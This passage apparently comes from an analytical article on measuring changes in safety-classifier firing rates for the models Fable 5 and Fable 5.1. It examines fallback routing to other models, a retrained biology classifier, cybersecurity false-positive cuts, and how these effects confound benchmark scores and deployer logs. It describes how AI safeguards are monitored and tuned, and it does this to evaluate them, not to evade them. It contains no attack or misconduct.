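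A log showing which tasks fell back would have settled whether the model or only the control had changed. If only the control had changed, tasks that Fable 5 completed alone should have scored about as well in July as in June. The scores by themselves are equally consistent with a model that had become worse at debugging, and Mercor's remark that the new release seems to struggle with diagnosis could be read that way. Anthropic's announcement makes the classifier the more likely explanation.

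### A different model behind the fallback

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says biology requests blocked on Fable 5 would now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. This should not have changed the firing rate, because the way the classifiers decided which requests to block had not changed.

It could still have disrupted a log. A deployer who counted biology firings by searching for answers from "Opus 4.8" would have seen the count drop to zero overnight. Replaying stored biology questions would have shown that Fable 5 still blocked the same ones, but that the answers were different and probably better. A text comparison on those questions would have raised an alarm even though Fable 5 itself hadn't changed. Recording the name of the answering model with each response would have been enough in this case to identify the cause without an announcement.

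The change also affects scores. If Opus answers around 40% of the questions on a science test in Fable 5's place, replacing Opus with a better model raises the score reported for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in June and cited 55.5% for it in September. The new fallback model could account for some of that increase, as could fewer fallbacks or a change in the test setup, but the company doesn't explain the increase.

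In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected the cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. This figure, which is easy to confuse with a later one, compares two models at one time and doesn't describe a change to Fable 5. According to the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic changed the safeguards it had used on Fable 5 only by permitting searches of source code for vulnerabilities. If so, that kind of request probably accounted for most of the cybersecurity firings on Fable 5. A provider can evidently reduce a firing rate severalfold by changing one rule in its policy.

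### The August biology update

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that a new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing across its products. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

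Biology fallbacks dropped sharply in August. A fall in the number of students asking about biology does not fully explain the drop, and may not explain any of it. An observer with only counts could reasonably have guessed that it did, because many schools and universities are closed that month.

Rerunning the 120 exam questions would have exposed the mistake within an hour. An 85% reduction applied evenly to the blocked questions would have cut their number from 43 to about six. An uneven fall would have been more informative. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would continue to fall back on virology, toxicology and molecular design, but would answer everyday health questions and schoolwork. If school biology questions had been released while most virology questions stayed blocked, that would have suggested that Anthropic had redrawn the boundary, because just raising the threshold would probably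 have released some questions in every subject.

Anthropic explained which part of the system had changed and why, but didn't say what share of all fallbacks concerned biology, so we can't tell how far the overall rate fell. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by about 43% if they made up half of all fallbacks, but by less than 9% if they made up a tenth. The August rate therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the June figure of "under 5% of sessions" by 0.15.

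Anthropic also said it had verified that the classifier would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no detection rate. Outsiders can use harmless exam questions to show that false alarms fell, but to test whether the classifier still catches harmful research, they would need prompts that most of them shouldn't write or send.

### Fable 5.1

The release of Fable 5.1 on September 1 was the hardest of these changes to interpret from outside, because a new model and changed controls arrived on the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports Anthropic's claim that its cybersecurity changes cut false positives by 60%. Traffic probably shifted too, because long-running agents became cheaper to operate. Axios'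 *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes a 75% price cut for material that Claude has already processed.

A deployer whose cybersecurity firings fell that month couldn't have told from its counts whether traffic, the model or the classifier was responsible. Sending August's prompts to both versions, as in the two-by-two comparison, would have removed the effect of traffic if Fable 5 was still available, but it wouldn't have separated the effects of the model and the classifier. Anthropic's 60% figure doesn't separate them either, because it refers to false positives and a deployer counts all firings. If nine firings in ten had been false, for example, a 60% cut in false positives would lower the firing rate by 54%.

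Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 before its release and found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens on its Intelligence Index. This figure isn't directly comparable with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks. If 8% of tasks still fell back, and the fallback model wrote half as many tokens per task as Fable 5.1 did on the rest, fallback would account for about 4% of tokens with no change in how often the classifiers fired.

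The index had also changed by September. It included newer versions of some benchmarks, and Fable 5's score had dropped from 64.9 in June to 62. Fallback requests, which had all gone to Opus 4.8 in June, now went to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. To find out whether the classifiers on Fable 5.1 fired less often, Artificial Analysis would have to count the tasks that fell back in September and run both versions of the model on the same tasks.
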